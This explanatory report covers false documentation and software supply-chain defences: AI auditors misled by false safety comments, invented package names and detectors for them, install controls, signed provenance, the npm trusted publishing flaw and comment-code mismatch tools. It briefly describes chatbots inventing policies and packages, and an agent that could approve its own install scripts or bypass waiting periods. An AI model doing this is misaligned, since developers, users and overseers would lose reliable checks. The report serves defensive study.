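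The researchers then fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance and tested seven more models. The average asymmetry was 0.16. About two-thirds of this came from models following false guarantees, and the rest from false alarms backfiring. False guarantees made four of the seven models significantly worse at detecting flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

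The models' written answers suggest a reason. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false guarantees. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false guarantees and 79% of the false alarms. It could disprove most of the false guarantees but usually hadn't tried. Part of the gap may still arise because finding an existing check is easier than establishing that there is none.

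In a small pilot with 30 pairs, the model also did worse with a checklist. Without any notes, it judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs. When the researchers turned the analyser's findings into a list of points to work through, the number fell to five or six, because the model called more functions safe once it had finished the list. Human auditors also work from lists, but the pilot is too small to support many conclusions about them.

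Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. An instruction that presented the guarantees as claims to verify raised detection by 18 percentage points in the first test, but by only 7 on new functions, which could be chance. It worked better to compare each note with the code in a separate request, then show the auditing model which notes the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%. Detection by a second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

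The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, so the results don't show how often real analysers give false guarantees. The models also saw each function on its own, whereas an agent can open the rest of the project. Other researchers disagree about how much unverified safety comments in code sway AI auditors.

The line "all input is validated" in a README is the same kind of claim as a false guarantee, so a model that reads it before auditing the code may also check the code less carefully. Nobody seems to have tested this with whole manuals. If the effect carries over, a false sentence in documentation could cause an auditing model to miss the flaw that makes the sentence false.

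### Tests that cannot find the problem

A test can create false confidence too, if it reports no problem because it doesn't work. Suppose that 40% of a company's servers have a certain flaw, and that a working test detects it 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance that a server still has the flaw is

(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

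If the test is broken and always gives a negative result, the chance is still 40%. That result looks the same as a negative from a working test, so an administrator who trusts the broken test will treat a 40% risk as a 3% risk and may put off the repair.

This became a practical concern in December 2025 with React2Shell, a severe flaw in the React web toolkit that let attackers run code on some servers. Supposed demonstrations of the attack spread quickly, and many did not work. Lachlan Davidson, who had discovered the flaw, warned that some worked only if the developer had exposed dangerous functions, which the real attack did not need. Davidson was concerned that people would test their own services with these demonstrations and wrongly conclude that the services were safe, a mistake that a faulty test can cause whether a person or a model wrote it.

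Established tools can fail in the same way. Mousavi and colleagues tried CryptoGuard, a scanner with a reputation for precision, but it missed the relevant mistakes in the encrypted-connection task, so they had two people review every program by hand instead. A developer who relied on the scanner alone could have received a clean report for a program that accepted impostors.

Testers can guard against this by first running the test on a system that they know has the flaw. If the test doesn't find the flaw there, a negative result on another system isn't evidence that the flaw is absent. The participants who tested their code in the experiment by Perry and colleagues had a different problem, which was that their tests checked whether the program worked as intended, and a program can do that without a protection.

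### Compliance reports and the Delve allegations

Most customers can't inspect a software supplier's servers, so they ask for an audit report. A common one is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls, usually after observing them for several months. The customer relies on the auditor, who relies on evidence from the supplier. If that evidence is only a document describing a control, perhaps none of the three has seen the control work.

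In March 2026, allegations against Delve, a startup that uses AI to automate compliance work, drew attention to this weakness. An anonymous former customer accused the company of generating fake compliance reports, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Delve, founded by two former MIT students, had joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million. Y Combinator has since quietly dropped it.

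In *Delve*, a long Substack post, the accuser, DeepDelver, described an email to several hundred clients that called Delve's audit reports fraudulent. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the post alleges that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when there was no evidence of access reviews, logging or incident-response tests. If this is true, the reports described nonexistent safeguards in the strict sense, and hundreds of companies may have relied on those reports.

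Delve denies it in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It attributes the similar wording across reports to standard frameworks. It describes its ready-made policies and board minutes as templates that customers must review and change, and says that other compliance platforms provide them too.

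A later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered customers free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that interacted with audits. It also promised to make clear on its platform that templates are only starting points. Kaushik still called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots, and said the attacker had bought the service under false pretences and stolen data. DeepDelver says the reports had been in a spreadsheet that anyone could open.

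The public statements don't settle who is right, and offering new audits doesn't prove the old ones were false. The disputed documents may also be ordinary templates rather than AI-written text. But even Delve's own account shows how a template could mislead. A template policy with the line "we review employees' access every quarter" describes a control before anyone has set it up. If the customer signs it without starting the reviews, and the auditor accepts the signed policy as evidence, the auditor will confirm a safeguard that doesn't exist.

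Each party may also assume that another has done the checking. The platform expects customers to correct the template, while customers may expect the auditor to catch whatever they missed. The company that receives the finished report doesn't see these assumptions. Sherry points out in *The Delve Scandal* that Delve's customers may have unknowingly passed false credentials to their business and government clients.

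DeepDelver treated nearly identical reports as a sign of fraud. As with privacy policies, that sign would disappear if a model wrote different text for each company.

### Who answers for a false statement

The best-known ruling on a false statement by a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after the trip, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

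The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statement accurate and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal awarded him about C$800, including interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. A company that publishes an invented safeguard may therefore get little protection from an accurate page elsewhere. Still, the ruling concerned a consumer and a refund, and it doesn't bind other courts. A professional deployer who could have tested the safeguard in five minutes might find it harder to show that relying on the manual was reasonable. Under the tribunal's reasoning, Anysphere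 would probably have been liable for its support bot's invented device limit if a customer had lost money over it.

Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to prove a loss. US consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive claims, including claims about security. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which only the participants in a call can unlock, while keeping keys that could give Zoom access. Zoom settled and agreed to set up a security programme. No AI was involved, but a model-written product page that made the same claim would be just as misleading.

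Two US states are applying consumer-protection law to statements about an AI system's safeguards. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, reports that their attorneys general each announced a lawsuit over the chatbot Grok on November 23, 2026. The defendants are SpaceX, its social-media business X Corp., and Grok's makers, the former xAI companies. According to the states, these companies assured users that the products were safe and the safeguards worked, while Grok was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented.

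Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, so it depends on whether the product did what the companies said it did. Oregon also challenges the product's design. These are allegations, and the statements at issue are the companies' own, not text that a model invented. If Virginia wins, other companies will have a stronger reason to test a safeguard before advertising it.

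The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the European Union. Most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to keep technical documentation showing how a product meets the requirements, and give users instructions for using it securely. A manufacturer can't meet these duties by describing a protection that the product lacks.

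Much of the false documentation traced so far has appeared in free software that nobody supplies commercially, which the Act largely exempts. Its licences also usually disclaim any warranty, so someone who follows an invented instruction from a volunteer's repository may have nobody to hold responsible.

Within a company, whoever approved the text is likely to get the blame. Di Filippo and colleagues asked their participants who would be responsible if an expert accepted a model-written rule that then missed an attack. Most named the human reviewer. One named the model, the system's designer and the reviewer, "but in practice the human reviewer".

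## Checking a package before it is installed

The simplest defence against an invented package is to look up its name before installing it. PyPI and npm return a 404 ("not found") error for a missing package. A program can check every package name in a model's answer this way in a few seconds. Until Eriksen registered the name, this check would have shown that the package in "npx react-codeshift" did not exist.

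After that day, the same lookup would have found a package. A lookup only shows whether somebody has registered the name, so it stops helping once an attacker registers it.

Registering package names in bulk is easy. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes 1,525 projects that appeared in mid-2025 with no code in them. Some of the names may have come from the commands of popular tools. PyPI's administrators learned of the projects from a user whose model, Claude Sonnet 4, had recommended installing something that did not exist. While the empty projects were online, a check that only looked up whether a name was registered would have passed all 1,525.

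A package name can also exist but belong to the wrong project. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that extracts tables from PDF files. The model writes "import tabula", which is correct because the package tabula-py loads under that name. The developer doesn't have the package, so the program stops with an error about a missing module called "tabula", and the developer runs "pip install tabula". The lookup and the installation both succeed because PyPI has a package called tabula, but it is a different project, and the right command was "pip install tabula-py".

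### What a package's record can reveal

*Names Can Hurt*, an August 2026 study of models small enough to run locally, adds a second check for package names that exist on PyPI. The researchers wrote 300 requests for Python code and gave them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their program extracted the package names from each answer and looked them up on PyPI. A classifier, a small model trained to separate real packages from invented ones, then checked the names that were listed there.

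Eight of the classifier's ten features came from the package's name, including its length, its similarity to a popular package's name and whether it contained words like "super" or "magic". The other two were the number of maintainers and whether the package's record linked to GitHub. If any name failed, the model tried once more, and then a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took over.

The small model's first answer passed for 186 of the 300 requests. A retry succeeded on 28 more and the larger model on another 14, for a total of 228 (76%). The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 requests it received, often by inventing the same names as the small model, so a backup model from another company might work better.

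The 76% is the share of requests where the detector ended up flagging nothing. This is not quite the share with no invented packages, because a false alarm counts as a failure and a missed invention counts as a success. The result also depends on the mix of requests, since the researchers designed 105 of them to provoke invented packages. The small model ran out of attempts on 73% of the hardest group of requests, but on none of the 20 data-engineering requests.

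Half of the detector's flags (90 of 179) were for names already on PyPI, but the researchers had not checked that all of these were squats or lookalikes. At least 54 of the 90 were for names used to import well-known packages, including 36 for "pil" (from Pillow), ten for "faiss" and four for "tabula". The program collected names from import statements as well as installation commands, so many of these flags may have come from correct code. The names are still risky to use in an installation command, but they are weak evidence that the model invented anything.

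A table of known pairs can prevent some of these false alarms. The detector's table has 24 entries, including one that links "cv2" to the package opencv-python. The detector consults the table only when PyPI has no package under the original name. If it used the table first, an attacker could register "cv2", the detector would check and approve opencv-python instead, and the user would install the attacker's package. Because of this precaution, the table never helps with a name like "tabula", which somebody has registered.

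The classifier's error rate is uncertain. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 across tests on names from seven models, but each test contained only 2 to 12 invented names. For two of the models, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 1, which covers every possible score.

A one-line rule did as well as the classifier, with an average F1 score of 0.99 against the classifier's 0.98. The rule flags any package whose record has neither a maintainer nor a GitHub link. Unregistered names have neither, so they would have made the test easy. Attackers could probably defeat the rule by adding a GitHub link to their package's page, but the researchers did not test this.

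### How rare errors produce false alarms

A detector that does well in a test can still be wrong most of the time in use, if invented packages are much rarer there. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, therefore argue that a detector should report a probability instead of a plain yes or no. By Bayes' formula, the probability that a flagged program really contains an invented package is

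P(invented | flag) = P(flag | invented) × P(invented) / P(flag).

The researchers collected 1,734 Python programs from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these programs, 244 (14%) imported a package that did not exist. The researchers' registry-based detector flagged 225 programs, with a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.881. It caught about 215 of the 244 and wrongly flagged about ten of the other 1,490, a false-alarm rate of 0.67%.

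Now suppose that a company runs the same detector on code in which only one program in 1,000 has an invented import. If the detector's error rates stay the same, then

P(invented | flag) = (0.881 × 0.001) / (0.881 × 0.001 + 0.0067 × 0.999) ≈ 0.12.

About 12% of the flags would be correct, compared with 96% in the test. Developers may start to ignore the flags if seven out of eight are false.

The one-in-1,000 figure is plausible. All 244 cases came from 600 programs that the models wrote for requests that named obscure or invented libraries. None of the other 1,134 programs contained an invented import. They were solutions to tasks from BigCodeBench, a standard coding test built around well-known libraries. The newer models Churilov tested invented names in 2% to 3% of their answers, but those questions covered a much wider range of software. How often a detector is right therefore depends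 heavily on what a team asks its models to write.

The test also shows the limits of using the registry to decide which names are real. A detector that only looked up each name got a perfect score because the researchers had used the same lookup to mark the answers. Hillah and colleagues call this score a degenerate upper bound. They also added a check of each package's record to find suspicious packages that do exist. This check flagged ten programs that used "pyzenith" or "chartcraft", two recently registered packages with no author listed. All ten flags counted as false alarms because both names were on PyPI.

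Both packages may be ordinary young projects, and the researchers don't suggest that either is malicious. Their detector gives such a package a 30% chance of being a problem, which is enough to prompt a review but not to block an installation. The 30% is an engineer's guess, equivalent to having seen ten similar packages, three of them bad. Each review updates the estimate, so if the first one finds a package legitimate, the estimate falls to 3/11, or about 27%.

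### Limiting what the model can write

Instead of checking names afterwards, a program can prevent a model from writing any name that is not on a list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, do this at the point where the model chooses each token. Normally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one. PackMonitor changes the scores while the model is writing an installation command:

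1. Before anyone uses the model, PackMonitor turns a list of 706,618 PyPI names into a map of which characters can follow which.
2. It reads the model's answer as it appears and does nothing until it finds "pip install" inside a block of code.
3. For each possible next token, it checks whether the text so far plus that token could still be the beginning of a listed name. If not, it sets the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero.
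4. It allows a space or a new line only when the model has written a complete name from the list.
5. When the command ends, it lets the model write freely again.

PackMonitor reduced the share of invented package names to zero in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as its design guarantees. Without it, the share ranged from 3.25% to 8.39%. Answers took 7% to 28% longer with PackMonitor. The paper's text lists the delay as at most 0.3 seconds, but its measurements show 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama. Building the map takes about 4.4 seconds, so PackMonitor builds it once and reloads it for each answer.

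PackMonitor guarantees that the package exists, but not that it is the right one. For example, a model may want to write "google-protobuf", which is not on the list, when the real package is called "protobuf". PackMonitor lets it begin with "google-" because many real names start that way. Once no listed name matches the rest, the model can't go back, so it has to finish with some other name that begins with "google-". The installation would have failed with the nonexistent name, but now it succeeds and installs an unnecessary package.

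Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They found that most of the models recommended about as many packages as before, but the number of packages doesn't show whether they suited the task. Scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, did not change. This suggests that PackMonitor does not harm ordinary code, but it is little evidence about package choice, since PackMonitor acts only on installation commands.

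A listed package can still be harmful. A list copied from PyPI includes every malicious package there that day, and it includes both "tabula" and "tabula-py". A company could instead use a list of packages that its own staff have reviewed, which would make the guarantee much more valuable. PackMonitor needs direct access to the model's token scores, so people who use a hosted chatbot depend on its provider to add something similar. So far it covers only "pip install" in chat answers, not the files in which projects list their packages or the commands that agents run.

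### Prompts, second looks and other settings

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven defenses that do not require retraining the model. The researchers tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 requests for package recommendations in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. With ordinary settings, an average of 29.7% of the recommended packages did not exist.

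Retrieval, which adds five relevant entries from the registry to the prompt, reduced this to 18.1%, the lowest average. It had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language (the paper's abstract gives 18). But in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 percentage points. The smallest Gemma model's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect that the npm index or the way their system searched it caused the increase, so a team that adds retrieval should measure its effect in the programming language they use before relying on it.

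Asking a model to review and correct its own answer reduced the average to 25.6%. So did always choosing the most likely next token. This takes much less computation and gave the most useful recommendations of the methods compared on usefulness. More elaborate ways of adjusting token choices were unreliable, and one of them, DoLa, raised the average to 38.0%.

All the methods did poorly when the request named a package that did not exist. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the share of invented names rose from 8–25%, depending on the language, to 47–77%. Retrieval and self-review helped most, and retrieval reduced one Gemma model's rate in Python from 77% to 11%. In Ruby, however, at least 55% of the names were still invented even with the best method for each model. These models are all small, and larger ones may do much better, but a team shouldn't expect a change of prompt to replace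 the lookup.

### Training a model against the registry

A developer can also train a model to stop inventing packages, for example by training it further on answers that contain only real package names. According to Liu and colleagues, a DeepSeek model that Spracklen's team had trained this way invented 2.66% of the packages it named, down from 16.14%. But it also became much worse at programming, with its HumanEval score falling from 72.6% to 45.7%.

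Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can target invented package names directly. The developer asks the model many programming questions and looks up each package it names in the package registry. If the package exists, training makes the model slightly more likely to name it again, and if not, slightly less likely. Nobody has to grade the answers by hand, so the developer can repeat this millions of times. The developer could also use the registry to choose which names to target with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

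Both methods work only if a package's existence is a good sign that its name is right, but anyone with a registry account can register an invented name. If a developer had used reinforcement learning in this way in December 2025, training would have discouraged the name react-codeshift, because the registry had no such package. In February 2026, after Eriksen had registered a placeholder, the same training would have encouraged the name. An attacker's package would have had the same effect. The names that models invent often are the most attractive to attackers and also come up most often in training, so a few registrations could make many of the rewards wrong.

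One remedy is to check the name against a copy of the registry from before the model began suggesting it. Churilov used registration dates for the same purpose when counting invented names. But an old copy also penalises useful new packages. A list of reviewed packages would avoid both problems, but staff would have to spend time maintaining it.

### Controls on installation

None of these methods can ensure that every name a model writes is safe, so teams also need controls on what happens when a person or an agent tries to install one. Each control stops a different failure:

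| Control | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | A changed file replacing one the project already uses | The project records a bad package from the start |
| Approved list | Installation of anything nobody has reviewed | An approved package turns malicious later |
| Waiting period | Malware that scanners find within the period | Malware goes unnoticed for longer |
| Disabled install scripts | Harmful code that runs during installation | The code runs when the program loads the package |
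| Human approval | An agent installing a package unseen | The person approves a plausible name |
| Limited permissions | Theft of keys and files the agent can't reach | The package goes into the finished product |

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a fingerprint of its contents. If an agent may install only what the lockfile lists, it can't add an invented package without changing that file, and a reviewer can see the change. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether a package is malicious, so somebody still has to judge each new entry.

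Waiting periods for new package releases have spread quickly. In *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, GitHub user mcollina explains that most malicious versions disappear from the registry within hours, so waiting a day avoids them. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has applied a 24-hour wait by default since version 11, released in April 2026. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that the three main Python installers, pip, uv and Poetry, now offer a similar setting, as does Ruby's Bundler. In July, GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages, began waiting three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes.

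For invented names, the delay works only if somebody examines the package during the wait. An attacker can also register a name, publish something harmless and add malicious code later, but the delay applies to each new version, so the malicious update would still have to go undetected for a day.

These settings could easily become nonexistent safeguards. npm counts the waiting period in days and pnpm counts it in minutes, so "7" means a week in npm and seven minutes in pnpm. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* explains that npm's setting is off by default and exists only from version 11.10. A guide that recommended it for an older version would describe a protection that isn't there. Users could also think the wait is off when it is in force, because npm's command for displaying the setting may show "null" even then.

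npm changed other defaults in version 12, which GitHub, its owner, released in July 2026. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains, packages can no longer run their own scripts during installation unless the user allows it. npm also refuses packages that come from Git repositories or web addresses instead of the registry, again unless the user allows them. pnpm had disabled the scripts of a project's dependencies by default in January 2025, eighteen months earlier, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

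The change removes one of the fastest ways to exploit an invented name, since a package's scripts could steal passwords before anyone had run the program. It would probably have stopped the probe registered under the name of Clerk's security command, because that probe ran on installation. But an attacker can still put harmful code elsewhere in the package, particularly in the main program, which a user of npx is asking to run.

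GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a command, "npm approve-scripts", that lets developers allow the scripts they need by adding trusted packages to a list in the project's package.json file. An agent with permission to run any command could run this one too, or override the waiting period with an extra option. Human approval therefore protects a project only if the agent can't grant it to itself. The approval request should also show the package's age, the location of its source code and the reason for installing it, because "tabula" looks as trustworthy as "tabula-py" by name alone.

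Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage when all the other controls fail. If the agent works in an isolated environment that contains no passwords and can connect only to the registry, a malicious package has little to steal and nowhere to send it. This protection ends when somebody moves the project, with the package in it, to a computer with passwords and unrestricted internet access.

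### Names that registries refuse

Registries can stop an attacker from taking a name. Since 2017, PyPI has rejected new packages named after modules in Python's standard library, as LWN reports. This guards against a predictable mistake by newcomers, who try to install modules that already come with Python. The rule also meant that Matěj, who wanted to maintain a module that Python was dropping, had to ask for an exception in *Allow nntplib on PyPI*.

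PyPI also compares new names with existing ones, but this catches only some lookalikes. A participant in the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI* found that PyPI refused "mcp-shield" as too close to another project, yet accepted "automta", which swaps the last two letters of the real package "automat". A stricter rule would reject many legitimate projects with short names. It would also miss most invented names, since few of them are close misspellings of real ones.

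Other rules make attacks harder without checking the package's name. PyPI now rejects disposable email addresses for new accounts. It also refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so an attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials can't add malware to a version that people already trust. The 14-day limit protects real packages but doesn't help when an attacker has openly registered an invented name.

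Some volunteers have tried to register risky package names before attackers do. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, one of them describes registering names that begin with "mcp-", which models and newcomers might guess when looking for agent tools. Another participant replied that mass registration breaks PyPI's rules and the volunteers should ask the administrators to prohibit the names instead. PyPI's support tracker has a category for such requests.

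Prohibiting a name is also technically better than reserving it with an empty package. Both stop an attacker from registering the name, but an empty package installs without an error, as Lanyado's did, and training that checks answers against the registry would count the name as correct. A prohibited name stays missing from the registry, so the install command fails and the user finds out that the instructions are wrong.

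## Checking where documentation comes from and whether its claims are true

Confirming who published a manual and confirming that its claims are true require different checks. A digital signature can show that the manual came unaltered from the vendor, but a signed manual may still contain false claims. Testing the product can expose them.

### How a signed provenance record works

Provenance is a record of who made an item, how, and from what. Most existing records cover software packages rather than manuals, but a package usually contains a README, and provenance can be recorded the same way for any file.

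npm has offered attestations, which are signed, machine-readable statements about an item, since 2023, and PyPI since 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). They use a format called in-toto, which pairs a file with a statement about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for what a statement about a build should contain and how well the build system must protect it. A release from GitHub to npm typically goes through four steps:

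1. **Build.** The maintainer starts a workflow, a file of build instructions in the project's repository. GitHub's servers follow the instructions and produce the package file.
2. **Statement.** A program calculates the file's fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It then writes an in-toto statement that pairs the fingerprint with the repository, the exact version of the source code and the workflow.
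3. **Signature.** GitHub gives the workflow a temporary proof of identity. Sigstore, a free signing service, exchanges this for a short-lived certificate that names the repository, the workflow and the branch or tag. The program signs the statement, so the maintainer has no long-term key that a thief could steal.
4. **Verification.** Before installation, another program recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature and compares the repository in the certificate with the one the user expects.

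It is easy to forget to compare the repository named in the certificate with the expected one. Without that comparison, a package from a stranger's repository passes verification, because its signature is genuine and its certificate correctly names the stranger. Checking for a familiar package name is a poor substitute. *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes agent plugins that had official-looking names but belonged to unrelated accounts.

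A missing provenance record is only weak evidence of an attack. According to npm's documentation, the registry doesn't support provenance for packages from private repositories, and maintainers can switch it off.

### How many packages have attestations

Estimates of how often packages have an attestation or similar record range from 2% to 43%, mostly because they count different things. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest release of packages across npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby, and found such a record for between 2.0% and 6.6% of them, depending on the registry. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation.

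*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the highest figures. It sampled packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and 43% of the npm packages and 40% of the PyPI packages had an attestation for at least one release. These figures are the better guide to actively maintained software because the lowest ones include many packages that nobody has updated for years.

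Much of the growth comes from trusted publishing. A maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish a package, and the registry accepts a temporary credential from that workflow instead of a stored password or token. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default.

An attestation identifies the source code, but somebody still has to check that this code produces the published file. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages independently, and 53% to 87% of the completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. The loosest match they accepted ignores differences in documentation, so even a successful rebuild may leave the README unchecked.

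### What a valid signature leaves open

On June 1, 2026, attackers published versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages that contained a credential-stealing worm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attackers used a maintainer's account to add a fake release workflow on temporary branches. The packages had valid SLSA provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another compromised package with valid provenance that September.

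Attestations are still useful after an attack. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders to an earlier attack on Ultralytics, a Python project, could audit what had happened because the project used attestations.

They do less to block attacks in advance. The installer pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found that it blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. A single security fix, which its maintainers had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 blocks. The rule also blocked 7.6% of 997 recently updated packages.

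The rule can work only if an earlier release had evidence to compare, and 17.5% of the attacked packages in a census of npm malware had such a release. The attackers could also have avoided detection in 15 of the 17 malicious releases that the rule flagged by adding their own evidence. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, so the wait is the better starting point for a team choosing between the two.

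Signed documentation can also be false without any attack. Suppose a vendor describes a planned security tool in the README but never releases it. The workflow still builds the package, the signature is valid and the certificate names the right repository. Clerk's faulty command also came from Clerk's own manual. According to a comment on Schneier's blog, the researchers who investigated it said that every layer of trust was intact except the one nobody thought to check.

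### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

When trusted publishing became available on npm, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) told maintainers that "npm will only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized". This was not true of more than 1,500 packages. The security company Bloom Security found that a stranger could publish new versions of them without stealing a password or key, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, October 2026).

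npm had recorded each authorised repository by its name, in the form "owner/repository". GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the workflow's proof of identity, but npm ignored the number until the repository had published the package for the first time. If a maintainer authorised a repository, never published from it and then renamed or deleted it, the old name could become available. An attacker could claim that name, add a workflow file with the right filename and get permission to publish.

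Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on a package of its own. Together, the exposed packages had more than a million downloads a month. Bloom estimates that agents install nearly 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, so a hijacked release could spread quickly.

A hijacked release would have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Since that repository had taken over the maintainer's old name, a user who compared only names might not have noticed the hijacking.

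Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). In its statement to Zorz, GitHub did not specify whether the fix also tied older authorisations to that identity if maintainers had already used them. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

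There is no sign that a model wrote GitHub's sentence. The sentence described a real safeguard that worked for most packages, which probably made the exception harder to notice.

### Labels and watermarks for AI-written text

A label is a notice that AI wrote or helped write a text. It can be visible to readers or stored in the file for other programs to read, but when someone copies a paragraph, either kind is usually missing from the copy.

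A watermark is part of the wording itself. In one common method, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 favoured tokens in a 200-token text, give or take 7. If a text contains 140, the excess is

(140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7 standard deviations,

which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

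Watermarking works only where the model has a choice of words. There is one correct way to write "minlen=8", so a configuration line or an installation command has almost no room for a watermark. In longer text, paraphrasing and translation weaken the watermark. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since many models don't add one.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide text generators to add machine-readable marks to the output, unless the tool only helps with standard editing. The article began to apply on August 2, 2026, though EU lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. People who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. This disclosure duty won't apply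 to many software manuals, either because their subject isn't a matter of public interest or because a maintainer has reviewed them.

Even a label that perfectly identified AI-written manuals would not show which manuals are false. If AI wrote a quarter of all manuals, and 10% of those and 5% of the human-written ones described a nonexistent safeguard, every 1,000 manuals would include 25 false ones from AI and about 38 from people. A reader who rejected every manual labeled as AI-written would avoid 40% of the false manuals but lose 24% of the accurate ones. The label is a reason to check a manual sooner, but checking it requires examining the software.

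### Comparing documentation with code

DocPrism, a tool from the University of British Columbia, looks for mismatches between a function and the comment that documents it. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) divide these mismatches into three types in *DocPrism*. In an over-promise, the comment describes behaviour the code lacks. In a direct mismatch, the two contradict each other. In an under-promise, the code does something the comment leaves out. A comment that describes a nonexistent safeguard would usually be an over-promise.

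Good comments are shorter than the code they describe, so models tend to report under-promises, where the code does something the comment doesn't mention. When simply asked to find inconsistencies, Llama 3.1 flagged at least 90% of functions and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%. DocPrism therefore has Llama summarise the comment and the code, then answer a separate question about each type of mismatch. It discards the under-promises and shows a developer the rest, with the conflicting lines highlighted.

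The researchers ran it on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects. It flagged 17% of them, about 338, and 63% of the flags were correct. The false-alarm rate can mean two things here:

- About 37% of the flags were false, or roughly 125 functions.
- At least 7% of the functions with accurate comments got a false flag (125 out of no more than 1,778).

Checking a flag by hand took 5 to 15 minutes, so the false ones alone would take 10 to 31 hours. Based on the correct flags, at least 11% of the functions had a faulty comment or faulty code. Developers wrote these comments for well-maintained projects, so the result is good evidence that human-written documentation needs checking too. The researchers did not search this collection for mismatches that DocPrism missed, and did not count safeguards separately.

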